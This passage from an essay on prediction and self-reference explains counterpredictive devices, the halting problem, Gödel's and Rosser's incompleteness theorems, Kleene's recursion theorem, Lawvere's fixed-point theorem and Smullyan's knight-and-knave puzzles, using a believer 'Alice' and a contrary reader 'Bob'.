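# Limits on predicting an agent that can read one's predictions

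## The believer, the reader and the question

Some predictions reach the agent they are about before it acts, and can change what it does. Logicians, philosophers and game theorists have studied how much a predictor can still get right in such cases, and they have found limits that better data and faster computers do not by themselves remove. Ismael (2019), in *Determinism, Counterpredictive Devices, and the Impossibility of Laplacean Intelligences*, describes a very simple device that raises the difficulty, a box with a green light and a red light. Someone feeds the box a prediction of which light it will flash, and the box flashes the other one.

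A hobbyist could wire the box, and a two-line computer program can do the same job with 0 and 1. The box needs no free will or randomness, and Ismael points out that it could exist in a universe where the laws of physics fix every later state from the earlier ones. A bystander who sees which prediction goes in knows which light will come on, so the difficulty of predicting the light arises only for the person whose own prediction goes in.

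We can call that person Alice and the box Bob. Alice is the believer. She may be a person, a computer program or a set of mathematical axioms, as long as she arrives at answers. Bob is the reader because he has access to Alice's prediction before he acts. He may also be a person or a machine.

Alice must answer the question "Which light will Bob show at noon?" before a deadline. *One Approach to the Necessary Conditions of Free Will* (Takács, 2024) adapts a version of the box from the philosopher Richard Holton in which the predictor must press a coloured button at 11:59 and a bulb lights at 12:00. Without the deadline, Alice could wait until current was already flowing to one of the bulbs and then report it, which would hardly be predicting. She can easily answer some related questions, such as "Will Bob do the opposite of what I predict?", to which the answer is yes. *An Essential Unpredictability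 in Human Behavior* (Scriven, 1965) considers the objection that this makes Bob predictable after all, and replies that it is a different prediction task. Knowing Bob's rule does not tell Alice which light to name. Alice may also stay silent, which will turn out to be one of her more defensible options.

### Three ways of reading

Bob can get hold of a prediction in several ways, and what Alice can keep to herself depends on which of them he uses.

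Suppose Alice announces her prediction and Bob responds to the announcement. Ismael's box works this way, because its input is a signal that may or may not match what Alice believes. Alice can then predict Bob correctly by lying. If she believes "green" and announces "red", Bob contradicts the announcement by showing green, so her belief is true even though her announcement is false. She can also keep her prediction secret, which Scriven still counts as predicting: "Secret predictions are still predictions; unmakable ones are not." In that case she writes her forecast down and hides it, and Bob acts as he would without any announcement.

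People can reveal a belief through their actions as well as their words. In one of Scriven's examples, an insurance agent looks over a driver's record and refuses him collision cover. The driver infers that the agent expects another accident, takes more care, and so proves the agent wrong. To hide his belief from the driver, the agent would have had to sell him the policy. A belief hidden this way is of little use, because the person who holds it can never act on it.

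Now suppose that Alice is a program and Bob can read the place in her memory where she stores her answer. If he finds "green" there, he shows red, whatever she said aloud. Bluffing no longer helps, because Bob is responding to what Alice believes rather than what she announces. Even a belief she keeps private can't be right.

Bob can also work out Alice's answer without reading her memory. He runs a copy of her program on the information she will use, then does the opposite of what the copy answers. Scriven's argument rests on this case, which he describes as replicating the prediction. Bob can learn Alice's belief this way even if she never reveals it, but he needs more than he would to read her memory. He needs the same data and enough time to finish before he has to act. Alice's answer must also follow from her program and data alone (if she tosses a coin along the way, his copy may get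 a different result). If Alice's program runs forever without giving an answer, so does the copy, so someone has to decide in advance what Bob does while he waits.

There is some dispute about how much these differences matter. In *Determinism and the Paradox of Predictability*, Rummens and Cuypers (2009) regard the choice between telling Bob and letting him recompute as not really significant. Ismael prefers the version in which Bob is told, because it then doesn't matter who calculates faster. Alice can have as much time and computing power as she likes, provided her prediction goes in before the light comes on. This seems right for the physics of the box, but the differences matter a good deal more for a theory of belief. Bob limits what Alice can truthfully say if he only hears announcements, but he limits what she can correctly believe if he inspects or recomputes her answer.

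### Contrary, compliant and indifferent readers

Bob responds to one of two predictions by showing one of two lights, so there are exactly four ways to wire him if his response isn't random.

| Reader | After "red" he shows | After "green" he shows | Predictions that come true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contrary | green | red | neither |
| Compliant | red | green | both |
| Indifferent, set to red | red | red | "red" |
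| Indifferent, set to green | green | green | "green" |

Most of science deals with things that don't read predictions, or with readers whose behavior doesn't change in response to them. Ismael's example is the effect of lower temperatures on the tides in New Zealand, which forecasts don't affect. In such cases there is one right answer, and evidence about the subject leads to it.

Alice cannot be wrong about a compliant Bob, who does whatever she predicts, but no amount of information about him gives her a reason to predict "red" rather than "green". Ismael gives the example of a machine that answers questions on a screen and is asked whether the answer about to appear is "yes". Either "yes" or "no" would be true. (If the question is instead whether the answer will be "no", both answers are false, as in the contrary case.) Ismael thinks we are all in the same position as Alice when we make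 up our minds. She treats a decision as a kind of self-fulfilling prediction, which a person is free to settle by preference because the evidence does not settle it.

With people, being contrary is a matter of degree and of what is at stake. Scriven gives a condition for it. Let *u* be the extra value that Bob gets from doing something Alice did not predict, and compare it with the values that the options have for him when she does predict them. Bob is contrary if

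*u* > (value of the best option) − (value of the worst option).

In Takács's example, a diner orders something else when a friend predicts that he will have the paella. Suppose the diner is Bob, the friend is Alice, and Bob values the paella at 10, the omelette at 6 and surprising Alice at 5. If she predicts the paella, the omelette is worth 6 + 5 = 11 to him, so he orders it. If she predicts the omelette, he orders the paella. But if surprising her is worth only 3, the omelette is worth at most 9, and he orders the paella whatever she predicts. He may still enjoy proving her wrong, but for her purposes he is now an indifferent reader.

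Whether these limits apply also depends more on the whole situation than on the kind of object being predicted. A comet can't read forecasts, but, as Scriven observes, a forecast of its return might prompt people to intercept and destroy it. The comet and the people together would then behave like a contrary reader.

### The vocabulary of programs and proofs

The central results concern programs and proofs, and they give strict senses to a handful of everyday words.

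A program is a finite list of instructions that a machine can follow without judgement. It halts if it stops after finitely many steps, as "count to ten and stop" does. The first example in Turing's *On Computable Numbers, with an Application to the Entscheidungsproblem* (1936) never halts, because its instructions amount to "print 0, print 1, start again".

Watching a program run does not always show whether it will halt. Suppose one program searches for two positive whole-number cubes that add up to a cube, and another searches for four positive whole-number fifth powers that add up to a fifth power. Each stops if it finds a solution. The first runs forever, because no such cubes exist. The second halts when it reaches 27⁵ + 84⁵ + 110⁵ + 133⁵ = 144⁵, but until then an observer would see only failed attempts from both. The halting problem is to find a general method that correctly determines,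 for any program and input, whether the program halts on that input.

A question is computable if a single program halts with the right answer in every instance. Whether a whole number is even is computable, because a program can check the last digit. Turing applied the word mainly to numbers. By his definition, π is computable because a machine can write out its decimals one after another, though it never finishes.

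The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems* gives the standard definitions for formal systems. A formal system has axioms, which are its starting statements, and rules of inference, which allow steps from some statements to others. A machine must be able to tell whether a given statement is an axiom and whether a given step obeys a rule. A theorem is any statement that can be derived from the axioms by the rules. For example, the language of a tiny system might contain "red lights at noon", "green lights at noon" and their negations. If its only axiom is "red lights at noon" and its only rule leads from that statement to "green does not light at noon", then those two statements are its only theorems.

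A system is consistent if it never yields both a statement and its negation, and complete if it yields one or the other for every statement in its language. The tiny system is both. A system is sound if everything it yields is true, and checking that here requires looking at the box. If green lights at noon, the system is consistent and complete but unsound. Without its axiom, the system has no theorems, so it is trivially sound, but it is incomplete because it yields nothing about either light. Restoring the axiom and adding "green lights at noon" makes the system inconsistent, since it then yields both that green lights and that green does not.

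A sound system is always consistent, because a statement and its negation are never both true, but the green light example showed that a consistent system can be unsound. Inconsistency is also a worse fault than the example suggests, because in ordinary logic every statement follows from a contradiction. An inconsistent system is therefore complete, but only because it proves every statement.

The same terms apply to Alice if we count whatever she comes to accept as her theorems. It can be hard to tell from outside that she is silent on a statement. A machine can print the theorems of a formal system one by one, but the list doesn't show whether a statement that hasn't appeared yet ever will.

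So far we have treated belief as all or nothing. A credence is a degree of belief expressed as a probability between 0 and 1. If Alice has credence 0.7 that red will light, she thinks 70 cents is a fair price for a ticket that pays a dollar if it does.

### Where the problem comes from

Kurt Gödel published the oldest of the results in 1931. He worked with one very comprehensive formal system, a variant of the logic in Bertrand Russell and Alfred North Whitehead's *Principia Mathematica*. He showed that if the system meets a condition somewhat stronger than consistency, some statements of arithmetic can be neither proved nor disproved in it. In 1936, J. Barkley Rosser showed that consistency is enough. Logicians needed an exact account of a mechanical procedure to extend the theorem to formal systems in general. Several appeared in the 1930s, and according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of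 Philosophy, Gödel stressed the importance of Turing's.

Turing did not state the halting problem, though textbooks usually credit him with it too. He asked whether a machine will keep printing figures for ever, and showed that no general process can decide this. Hamkins and Nenu (2024), in *Did Turing prove the undecidability of the halting problem?*, note that the 1936 paper lacks the term, the modern formulation and the usual self-referential proof. Lucas (2021), in *The origins of the halting problem*, partly supports the view that the problem's name, and apparently its first statement, come from a 1958 book by Martin Davis. Petzold (2007), in *Turing and the Halting Problem*, reports that Davis believed he had been using the term in lectures since 1952.

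In 1950 Karl Popper took the question into physics, asking whether a predicting machine that is itself part of the physical world could forecast its own future. One of his three arguments drew on Gödel to show that the machine cannot predict whether it will later be able to answer a certain question about the consistency of its own information. Rummens and Cuypers object that a better machine would reject mathematical questions with an error message, which would be easy to predict. Their objection seems a good one. Popper's example did not include anyone who responds to the prediction. Scriven's 1965 paper centred on such a person, a subject who knows everything the predictor knows and wants to prove him wrong.

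David Lewis, I. J. Good and Alvin Goldman were among the philosophers who took up the problem in the following years. Rummens and Cuypers judge that the debate ended without a clear result, and its main disagreement persists. They think the difficulty arises because a prediction is a physical event with its own effects. Takács sides with Victor Gijsbers, who holds that the difficulty is logical and follows from the undecidability of the halting problem.

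Scriven's work was already close to game theory. He wrote in terms of utilities, and his cases included bluffing at poker and a wartime enemy choosing which city to bomb. Each poker player is both a believer and a reader, because he tries to predict opponents who are also trying to predict him. Theorists who later modeled players as programs with access to one another's code therefore faced Alice's problem in both roles at once.

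## The diagonal argument, step by step

The proof is simplest when Alice and Bob are both programs and the question is whether Bob halts. Alice takes the text of any program, runs with no time limit, and outputs "halts", "never halts" or nothing. Bob obtains his own text, runs Alice on it and does the opposite of what she answers.

```
program Bob:
    t = the text of Bob
    answer = Alice(t)
    if answer is "never halts": stop
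    otherwise: repeat this line forever
```

If Alice answers "halts", Bob stays on his last line forever, so she is wrong. If she answers "never halts", he halts at once, so she is wrong in that case too.

The remaining case is that Alice gives no answer. She may work on the question forever, in which case Bob waits forever on his second line, or she may give up and return a blank, which sends him to his last line, where he runs forever. Either way Bob never halts, and Alice did not say so. If she had answered "never halts", Bob would have halted and her answer would have been wrong.

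Whatever program we choose for Alice, she gives either a wrong answer or no answer about the Bob built from her, so no program solves the halting problem. The proof doesn't depend on how Alice works, because Bob only has to run her. She might simulate programs, search for proofs or consult a huge table of known cases.

We could try to repair Alice by adding a line that makes her answer "never halts" when given Bob's text. This works for Bob, who still runs the old Alice and waits forever for her answer. The new Alice can predict him much as a bystander can predict the box with two lights. But someone can now build a second Bob who runs the new Alice. Logicians call this a diagonal argument, a proof that builds a case that differs from every entry on a list by disagreeing with each entry at one place. Here the list contains every possible Alice, and each fails on at least one program.

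### How a program can contain its own text

Bob's first line is possible because his text can contain a shorter code or name for itself. It couldn't contain a complete copy of itself and a few more lines, because it would then be longer than itself. Svozil makes both points about finite descriptions in *Undecidability everywhere?*.

One solution is for somebody else to give Bob his own text. In the usual textbook proof, which Hamkins and Nenu set out in *Did Turing prove the undecidability of the halting problem?*, a program *q* takes any program *p* as input. It checks whether *p* halts when given its own text, and then does the opposite. The contradiction comes when we run *q* on *q*. Hamkins and Nenu find this argument in a 1952 textbook by the logician Stephen Kleene, six years before Davis's book.

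Bob can also work out his text for himself. The trick already works in English:

> Write the following twice, the second time in quotation marks: "Write the following twice, the second time in quotation marks:"

Anyone who obeys this instruction writes out the whole instruction, including the quoted part. The quoted words do two jobs, since the writer copies them once as plain text and once as a quotation. Higuchi (2025), in *A Survey on Lawvere's Fixed-Point Theorem*, explains how a short program in the language Python prints itself by the same method. With two more lines, such a program becomes Bob:

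```
s = 's = %r\nt = s %% s\nif alice(t) != "never halts":\n    while True: pass'
t = s % s
if alice(t) != "never halts":
    while True: pass
```

The first line stores a template, which is the text of the program with a gap, marked `%r`, where the template itself belongs. The second line fills the gap with a quoted copy of the template, so `t` now holds all four lines exactly as they appear above. (Alice's code is missing here. In a complete program it would stand at the top, and the template would include it too.)

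Kleene's recursion theorem guarantees that this is always possible. Let *f* be any mechanical way of turning one program text into another. By the theorem, some program *e* behaves exactly as *f*(*e*) does. To get Bob, let *f* turn any text *x* into the program "run Alice on *x* and do the opposite". Bob is then the program *e*, which behaves like "run Alice on *e* and do the opposite".

For any program text *x*, let *q*(*x*) be the program "run *x* on its own text, and if the output is a program, run that". A machine can write down *q*(*x*) without running *x*. Let *b* be a program that turns *x* into *f*(*q*(*x*)), and let *e* be *q*(*b*). When we run *e*, it runs *b* on the text of *b*. The output is *f*(*q*(*b*)), which is *f*(*e*), and *e* then runs it. So *e* does whatever *f*(*e*) does.

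The two programs need not have the same text. Higuchi points out that if we number all programs and let *f* add 1 to each number, *f* changes every number, but the theorem still guarantees that some program behaves like the next one. Kleene published the result in 1938, in the last two lines of a section of a short note. *Kleene's Amazing Second Recursion Theorem* (Moschovakis, 2010) reports that when students asked Kleene how he had found the proof, he answered, perhaps jokingly, that he had just "fiddled around" with one of the assumptions.

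This theorem also lets Bob contradict predictions about things other than halting. Hamkins and Nenu describe a case in which Alice has to add two numbers whose decimals come from two programs. The first program prints 0.222… forever. The second is Bob, who prints 0.777… while running a copy of Alice to see how her total begins. If she begins with 0.9, he switches to 8s, which pushes the sum above 1. If she begins with 1.0, he switches to 0s, which keeps the sum below 1. If she never prints a digit, he keeps printing 7s and the sum is exactly 1. Both 0.999… and 1.000… are correct ways to write that sum, but if Alice had started to print either one, Bob would have changed his digits and made her wrong.

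### Gödel's version

Now let Alice be a formal system. She lists her theorems without end instead of answering questions one at a time. Bob searches the list for one particular statement and halts only if it appears.

```
program Bob:
    g = the statement "Bob never halts"
    for each theorem on Alice's list:
        if the theorem is g: stop
```

In *g*, "Bob" stands for his full text, which he obtains as before. The proof follows Fenner's *Gödel's Incompleteness Theorem for Computer Users* (2007), which sets two requirements for Alice. First, a machine must be able to check her proofs. Bob can then produce her list himself by going through all possible strings of text, shortest first, and keeping the correct proofs. Fenner thinks a good student could write the proof checker in a few weeks.

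Second, Alice must be able to verify finite computations. For any program and any number of steps, she must be able to prove that the program has halted by then, if it has, or that it is still running, if it is. The usual axioms of arithmetic are strong enough for this. The proof is in effect a record of the run, in which each step follows from the previous one by the rules of the machine.

Suppose Alice proves *g*. Then *g* is on her list, so Bob finds it and stops, say at step 5,000,000. Because that run is finite, Alice can verify it, so she also proves "Bob halts" and contradicts herself. A consistent Alice therefore never proves *g*. Bob searches her list forever without finding it, so *g* is true.

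This shows that a consistent Alice misses a truth, but she might still prove the negation, "Bob halts". That would be false, since Bob never halts, but it need not contradict anything else she proves. Alice can verify that Bob is still running after ten steps, a million, or any other number we name, and each of these facts is compatible with his stopping later. *Incompleteness Ex Machina* (Oberhoff, 2019) compares the cases and shows that proving the negation need not lead to a contradiction, either in Gödel's own argument or in the version with programs.

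Consistent systems can make this mistake. Fenner starts with a consistent system, which cannot prove its own *g*, and adds "Bob halts" as an axiom. The enlarged system is still consistent, because a contradiction in it would have given the old system a proof of *g*. But Bob is still searching the old list and never halts. In *Incompleteness ex machina*, Aaronson (2018) gives a similar example by adding to the standard axioms of set theory the claim that those axioms are inconsistent. The resulting system proves that a search for a contradiction in set theory will succeed, though presumably the search never will.

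To finish the proof, Fenner assumes that Alice is never wrong when she proves that a program halts. Under this assumption, she proves neither *g* nor its negation. This is a form of Gödel's first incompleteness theorem: a system is incomplete if a machine can check its proofs, and if the system can verify finite computations and never wrongly proves that a program halts. Gödel's 1931 assumption was slightly different. Applied to Bob, it requires that Alice not prove "Bob halts" while also proving, for each number *n*, that Bob is still running after *n* steps. *Godel's Incompleteness Phenomenon* (2012) places this assumption between soundness and consistency in strength.

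Gödel's own statement was about numbers, which he used to encode formulas and proofs. It amounted to "this statement has no proof in the system", which is true exactly when *g* is. Oberhoff argues that the hard part of Gödel's paper was getting arithmetic to describe computation, and that the incompleteness theorem follows quite easily once that is done.

### Rosser's improvement

Gödel's Bob reacts to only one of the two statements Alice might prove about him. Rosser's improvement makes him react to whichever she proves first. Fenner has Bob print "yes" or "no", but we can use red and green lights instead.

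```
program Bob:
    r = the statement "Bob shows red"
    for each theorem on Alice's list:
        if the theorem is r: show green and stop
        if the theorem is the negation of r: show red and stop
```

If Bob finds a proof of *r* first, he shows green and stops. Alice can verify this finite run, including the fact that Bob stopped without showing red, so she also proves the negation of *r*. If he finds a proof of the negation first, he shows red and stops. Alice can verify that run too, so she also proves *r*. In both cases she contradicts herself. A consistent Alice therefore proves neither statement, and Bob searches forever without showing a light. "Bob does not show red" is then true, but Alice cannot prove it.

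We no longer have to assume that Alice is right about which programs halt. Gödel's version had a gap because Alice could wrongly prove that Bob halts, and no finite run would refute her. Rosser's Bob responds to either statement in finitely many steps, so Alice can expose the mistake by checking the computation. In Oberhoff's version, Bob either halts or enters a loop, so Alice must also be able to prove that a very simple loop never ends, which is only a slightly stronger requirement.

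Rosser's original statement, in Oberhoff's paraphrase, was that for every proof of it there is a shorter disproof. The version with programs is also fairly old. *Rosser's Theorem via Turing machines* gives a short proof of this kind and notes a basically similar one in a 1967 textbook by Kleene.

### Dropping the premises

All these proofs make three necessary assumptions: Alice is computable, Bob can run her, and he can do the opposite of what she predicts.

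Suppose first that Alice is not computable. She might be an oracle, an imagined device that answers questions a program could not answer by itself. An oracle could correctly predict whether each ordinary program halts without contradiction, because no ordinary program can run her and so none can play the contrary Bob. The contradiction returns if programs can consult the oracle. Hamkins and Nenu note that the halting argument works for essentially any notion of computation, including machines with oracles. However powerful Alice is, if Bob can ask her about himself, she will again be wrong or silent.

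Much the same is true of formal systems. If we take every true statement of arithmetic as an axiom, the resulting system is sound and complete, but no machine can tell which statements are axioms, so Bob has no list to search. *Godel's Incompleteness Phenomenon* makes this point by comparing two of Gödel's theorems. His earlier completeness theorem implies that any consistent theory can be extended to a complete one. His incompleteness theorem shows that there is no constructive way to do this for sufficiently strong theories.

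A computable Alice may be able to predict Bob if he cannot run her. For example, Bob might be written in a programming language with no open-ended loops, in which every program finishes and shows red or green. Alice can predict any program in this language by running it to the end. She cannot be written in the language herself, because Bob could then run her and show the other light. Bob may instead lack the time to run her. If he gives up on her after 1,000 steps and stops, Alice can simulate him until he stops and then correctly answer "halts".

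Finally, suppose Bob can run Alice but cannot do the opposite of what she predicts. If he does whatever she predicts, either "halts" or "never halts" would be correct. Mathematicians call such a prediction a fixed point because it is still correct after Bob reacts to it.

Some readers are neither contrary nor fully compliant. Suppose Alice must predict which numbers Bob will print. Bob reads her prediction and follows two instructions from an example of Higuchi's: always print 4, and also print 7 if the prediction includes both 1 and 2. Alice can start with the empty prediction, and Bob would print only 4. If she then predicts only 4, he prints only 4, so her prediction is a fixed point.

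This works because adding numbers to the prediction never makes Bob print fewer. *From Lawvere to Brandenburger-Keisler* (Abramsky and Zvesper, 2010) cites a theorem of Tarski and Knaster that guarantees a fixed point for any reaction of this kind. An instruction such as "print 4 unless the prediction includes 4" removes the guarantee. If that were Bob's only instruction, he would be contrary about 4.

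The proofs about formal systems also require that Alice can describe Bob's program and verify its runs. The tiny system whose only axiom was "red lights at noon" could do neither, which is why it could be both consistent and complete.

### The common pattern

In 1969 the mathematician F. William Lawvere identified the step that these arguments share. He stated it in category theory, a very abstract branch of algebra, but a table is enough to show how it works. Each program in the table below reads the text of a program and then shows red or green.

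| | Text of program 1 | Text of program 2 | Text of program 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program 1 | **red** | green | green |
| Program 2 | green | **green** | red |
| Program 3 | red | red | **red** |

The entries in bold form the diagonal, which shows how each program responds to its own text. From top to bottom, they are red, green, red. Swapping the colors gives green, red, green, which matches no row of the table. It differs from the first row in the first column, from the second row in the second, and from the third row in the third. We could add the missing row as program 4, but then the table would need a column for the text of program 4, and swapping the colors on the longer diagonal would give another missing row.

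Lawvere's theorem describes what would happen if no row were missing. Call a table complete if every possible way of assigning responses to the columns appears as one of its rows. Write *E*(*p*, *q*) for the response of program *p* to the text of program *q*, and let *g* be any reaction, meaning a rule that turns each response into a response. Apply *g* to every entry on the diagonal. Because the table is complete, the result is one of its rows, say row *k*, so for every *q*

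*E*(*k*, *q*) = *g*(*E*(*q*, *q*)).

This holds for every column, including column *k* itself:

*E*(*k*, *k*) = *g*(*E*(*k*, *k*)).

So *g* leaves the response *E*(*k*, *k*) unchanged, which means that response is a fixed point of *g*. If the table were complete, every reaction would have a fixed point. But "do the opposite" has none, because it turns red into green and green into red. A complete table of reds and greens therefore cannot exist. Abramsky and Zvesper explain that for ordinary sets the theorem is useful only in this reverse direction, because whenever there are two or more responses, some reaction has no fixed point.

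Alice faces this problem if she tries to predict every entry in such a table for all programs. If she were computable and always right, Bob could take any text, ask her how that program responds to itself, and show the other colour. His responses would then differ from every row, but he is a program and so must have a row of his own. In *A Universal Approach to Self-Referential Paradoxes, Incompleteness and Fixed Points*, Yanofsky restates Lawvere's theorem without category theory and concludes that the apparent paradoxes are limits that a system cannot exceed without becoming inconsistent. Higuchi adds that applying the theorem to a particular case still requires showing, for example, that programs can handle their own texts or that arithmetic can describe its own proofs.

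Real programs sometimes run forever, so a table of all programs also needs blank entries. A single program can run any other program on any text, so the table contains every row that a program can produce, including the row of a Bob who does the opposite. By Lawvere's argument, his reaction must then have a fixed point, which is the blank. Bob turns red into green and green into red, but while Alice is silent he can only wait, so he is silent too. A Bob who responded to permanent silence by showing red would have no fixed point. But no program can do that in general, because however long Alice has been silent, she may still be about to answer.

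## Silence, error and contradiction

A contrary Bob forces Alice to stay silent, say something false or contradict herself, and some of these failures do far more harm than others. If she only stays silent, she is incomplete but sound, so anyone who relies on her sometimes gets no answer but never a wrong one. If she accepts "Bob halts" when he runs forever, she is unsound, but she may still be consistent and right about most other things. If she accepts both "Bob halts" and "Bob never halts", she is inconsistent, and in ordinary logic a contradiction implies every statement, so none of her other conclusions can be relied on.

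If Alice believes a contradiction, she can infer any statement in two steps. Suppose she believes both "red lights at noon" and "red does not light at noon". From the first, she can infer "red lights at noon or the moon is made of cheese", because an "or" statement is true whenever one of its parts is. Her second belief rules out the first part, so she concludes that the moon is made of cheese. She could infer any other statement the same way, including "the moon is not made of cheese", so her accepting a statement is no longer a reason to think it true. People with conflicting beliefs rarely reason like this, and some logicians work with systems that forbid one of the two steps, but the proofs about Alice use ordinary logic, which allows both.

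### The islander's remark

The logician Raymond Smullyan turned these failures into a puzzle in *Forever Undecided*. Every native of his island is either a knight, who makes only true statements, or a knave, who makes only false ones. A native tells a visitor, "You will never believe that I am a knight." The visitor corresponds to Alice and the native to Bob, because the native is a knight if the visitor never believes he is one and a knave if the visitor does.

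Smullyan assumes that the visitor, Alice, believes the rules of the island and eventually draws every conclusion that follows from her beliefs by simple logic. He also assumes that she is "normal", meaning that whenever she believes something, she comes to believe that she believes it. So Alice accepts the statement "He is a knight if and only if I never believe that he is a knight."

Suppose she comes to believe that the native is a knight. Because she is normal, she also believes that she believes it. But a knight's remark is true, so she must also conclude that she never believes it. This contradicts her other belief, and she will now believe anything. If she were not normal, she might avoid the contradiction and instead be what Smullyan calls peculiar. She would believe that the native is a knight and wrongly believe that she doesn't believe it, which need not be a contradiction.

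Suppose Alice comes to believe that the native is a knave. A knave's remark is false, so she concludes that she believes, or will one day believe, that he is a knight. But if she is consistent she never believes this, as we have just seen, so she is wrong about her own mind. She is also wrong about the native, because his remark is true. Smullyan calls a reasoner unstable if he believes that he believes something but never does believe it. If Alice were stable, she would also come to believe that the native is a knight, and would contradict herself.

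If Alice is both consistent and stable, she therefore never decides whether the native is a knight. A bystander who knows she is consistent and stable can work out that the native is a knight. Alice can't reason the same way, because she would have to assume her own consistency, which raises other difficulties. Staying undecided takes no skill, since, as Smullyan points out, the native could truthfully make the same remark to a corpse.

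*Forever Undecided* also contains a shorter argument about a man called Paul, who never believes anything false. The argument doesn't assume that Paul is normal, or even that he can reason. A native says, "Paul will never believe that I'm a knight." If Paul ever believed that the native was a knight, the remark would be false, so the native would be a knave and Paul would be wrong. So Paul never believes it, which makes the remark true and the native a knight. Paul never believes that the native is a knave either, because that would be false. Anyone who never believes anything false must therefore stay silent on whether such a native is a knight or a knave, however she arrives at her beliefs.

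Alice could be wrong but consistent only because she could be unstable. A native can remove this option by saying instead, "You will never believe I'm a knight before you believe I'm a knave." Suppose that Alice remembers the order in which she formed her beliefs. If she is consistent and decides that he is a knight, she remembers that she had not first decided he was a knave. She sees that his remark is false, so she must also believe that he is a knave. If she instead decides that he is a knave, she remembers that and sees that his remark is true, so she must also believe that he is a knight. Either decision would make her inconsistent, so consistency alone is now enough to keep her undecided. This is another form of Rosser's improvement.

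She could also stop believing the rules of the island. Smullyan recommends this to any visitor who hears such a remark, but adds that mathematical systems do not have the option. Alice doesn't have it either when she predicts a program, because she can check from Bob's text that he will do the opposite of what she proves. It is also hard to ban such statements from her language. Ahrenbach (2024), in *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents*, shows that the most common logic of belief becomes inconsistent once it can express them, and argues that a logic that cannot express them is unsuitable for humanlike agents.

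### An error that no run exposes

We can make a consistent but unsound theory of arithmetic, as Aaronson did for set theory, by adding an axiom that ordinary arithmetic is inconsistent. If ordinary arithmetic is consistent, this axiom is false, but it does not lead to a contradiction. If it did, ordinary arithmetic could refute the axiom and so prove its own consistency, which Gödel's second incompleteness theorem rules out.

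The enlarged theory also proves that it is inconsistent, because it contains all the old axioms and would inherit any contradiction in them. Smullyan notes that a reasoner who believes he is inconsistent need not be, although he must have at least one false belief. If he is also stable, he really is inconsistent. The enlarged theory is consistent but unstable, because it proves that it proves a contradiction but never proves one.

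The theory can remain consistent despite this falsehood for the same reason that Alice could wrongly prove "Bob halts". For any single proof from the old axioms, the theory can prove that it does not end in a contradiction, but none of these results contradicts the claim that some other proof does. Logicians call a theory with this fault ω-inconsistent. Smullyan compares it to a cheque marked "payable at some bank" in a universe with infinitely many banks. However many banks a customer has tried without success, there are always others left to try.

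If Alice wrongly says that Bob halts, running him will never expose her error, because "no amount of waiting can confirm non-halting" (*Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory*, 2025). If she wrongly says that he never halts, running him will expose the error as soon as he stops.

Reasoning can sometimes show that a program will never stop, which waiting alone cannot do. Valmari (2013), in *Asymptotic Proportion of Hard Instances of the Halting Problem*, describes a tester that runs a program for up to 9^(9^*n*) steps, where *n* is the combined size of the program and its input. If the program stops, the tester answers "yes". If the program returns to an earlier state, with the same memory and next instruction, it must repeat forever, so the tester answers "no". Otherwise the tester answers "I don't know". No real computer could finish the longer runs, and even in theory the tester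 cannot classify some programs. *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory* explains that programs can loop in ever more convoluted ways, and no fixed algorithm can detect them all.

An Alice who proves theorems and can verify finite computations would contradict herself if she wrongly proved that a program never halts, because she could also verify the run in which it halts, as with Gödel's Bob. So if we know only that she is consistent, we can trust her proofs that a program never halts, even though they are claims about infinitely many steps. She can still be wrong when she proves that a program halts. This applies even to arithmetic with the false axiom.

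A false claim that a program halts can go unrefuted only if the claim has no deadline. If "Bob halts within a million steps" is false, running Bob for a million steps will refute it. The question about the lights also had a deadline, so if Alice predicted the wrong light, everyone can see that at noon.

### Adding what is missing

If Alice is sound, we can add the truth she missed, "Bob never halts", to her axioms, and she remains sound. But someone can then write a new Bob that she can't predict, as happened when we patched Alice the program.

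Valmari repeats this kind of patch with testers that may answer "I don't know" but are never wrong. Each new tester fails on another program, on which all the earlier testers also failed. Every tester therefore fails on infinitely many programs, but no program makes all of them fail. So a particular Bob is unpredictable only to the Alices he was built to contradict and to others that share their gaps.

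Alan Turing and later Solomon Feferman studied a more ambitious repair, which adds whole families of axioms at once. The first Alice accepts ordinary arithmetic. A second Alice also accepts that whatever the first one proves is true, a third accepts the same about the second, and so on. After all of these comes an Alice who accepts everything that any of them accepts, and the sequence then continues from her in the same way.

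*On the hierarchy of natural theories* (2021) reports Feferman's theorem that every true statement of arithmetic has a proof at some level of such a hierarchy. This includes the statement "Bob never halts" for every Bob that never halts.

The right level is hard to find. Past the finite levels of the hierarchy, we need a program to describe which Alices come below a given one, and Turing found a way to hide the answer to a question in that description. For example, the program could run Bob while it lists the lower levels, and keep them in the proper order only as long as he hasn't halted. It then describes a genuine level only if Bob never halts, so anyone with good grounds for choosing that level must already know that he never does.

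Some paths up the hierarchy also pass through proofs of every truth of arithmetic, but according to *On the hierarchy of natural theories*, identifying such a path is harder than identifying the truths themselves. Feferman stressed that this difficulty limits what his theorem can tell us about knowledge. *Feferman's completeness theorem* (2024) describes the result as negative for a related reason. All the proofs appear below a fixed height, so the height at which a statement first becomes provable is not a good measure of how strong a theory it needs. At any level a program can describe, a machine can list what Alice proves, so there is a Bob for her.

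### Changing what the belief means

Adding an axiom helps only if the missing statement is true. Pavlovic and Pavlovic (2023) add, in *From Gödel's Incompleteness Theorem to the completeness of bot religions*, that rescuing a false claim requires changing the interpretation of the theory until the claim is true.

Logicians can do this with the arithmetic that contains the false axiom. Because the theory is consistent, some collection of objects makes all its axioms true. It contains 0, 1, 2 and so on, plus extra "numbers" larger than all of these, one of which stands for the supposed proof of a contradiction. "Bob halts" can be true in this sense if the number of steps he takes is one of the extra numbers, which no real machine ever reaches. The belief is then true, but it is no longer about how long Bob runs. Similarly, if Alice predicts red and Bob shows green, she could make her prediction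 true by deciding that "red" means whatever he shows, but then it wouldn't tell anyone which light would come on.

Pavlovic and Pavlovic treat an explanation as a program that computes predictions, and consider cases where the outcome depends on which explanation people hold. They prove that there is always a self-confirming explanation, which predicts exactly what happens when people hold it. The proof uses a method similar to that of Kleene's recursion theorem. This doesn't help Alice predict a contrary Bob, because the only explanation that fits him never produces a prediction.

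They also construct explanations that account in advance for every later revision of a person's beliefs, so that no observation can count against them. They call both constructions toy examples, and say that with slightly more work the explanations could be false as well as unfalsifiable. The main objection to this repair seems to be that Alice can still make errors, even though she never has to admit one.

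### Are these cases contrived?

Bob is an odd program, written only to contradict Alice. One might hope that, as Valmari puts it, "only rare artificial contrived programs" cause trouble. Alice's failures would then matter little in practice.

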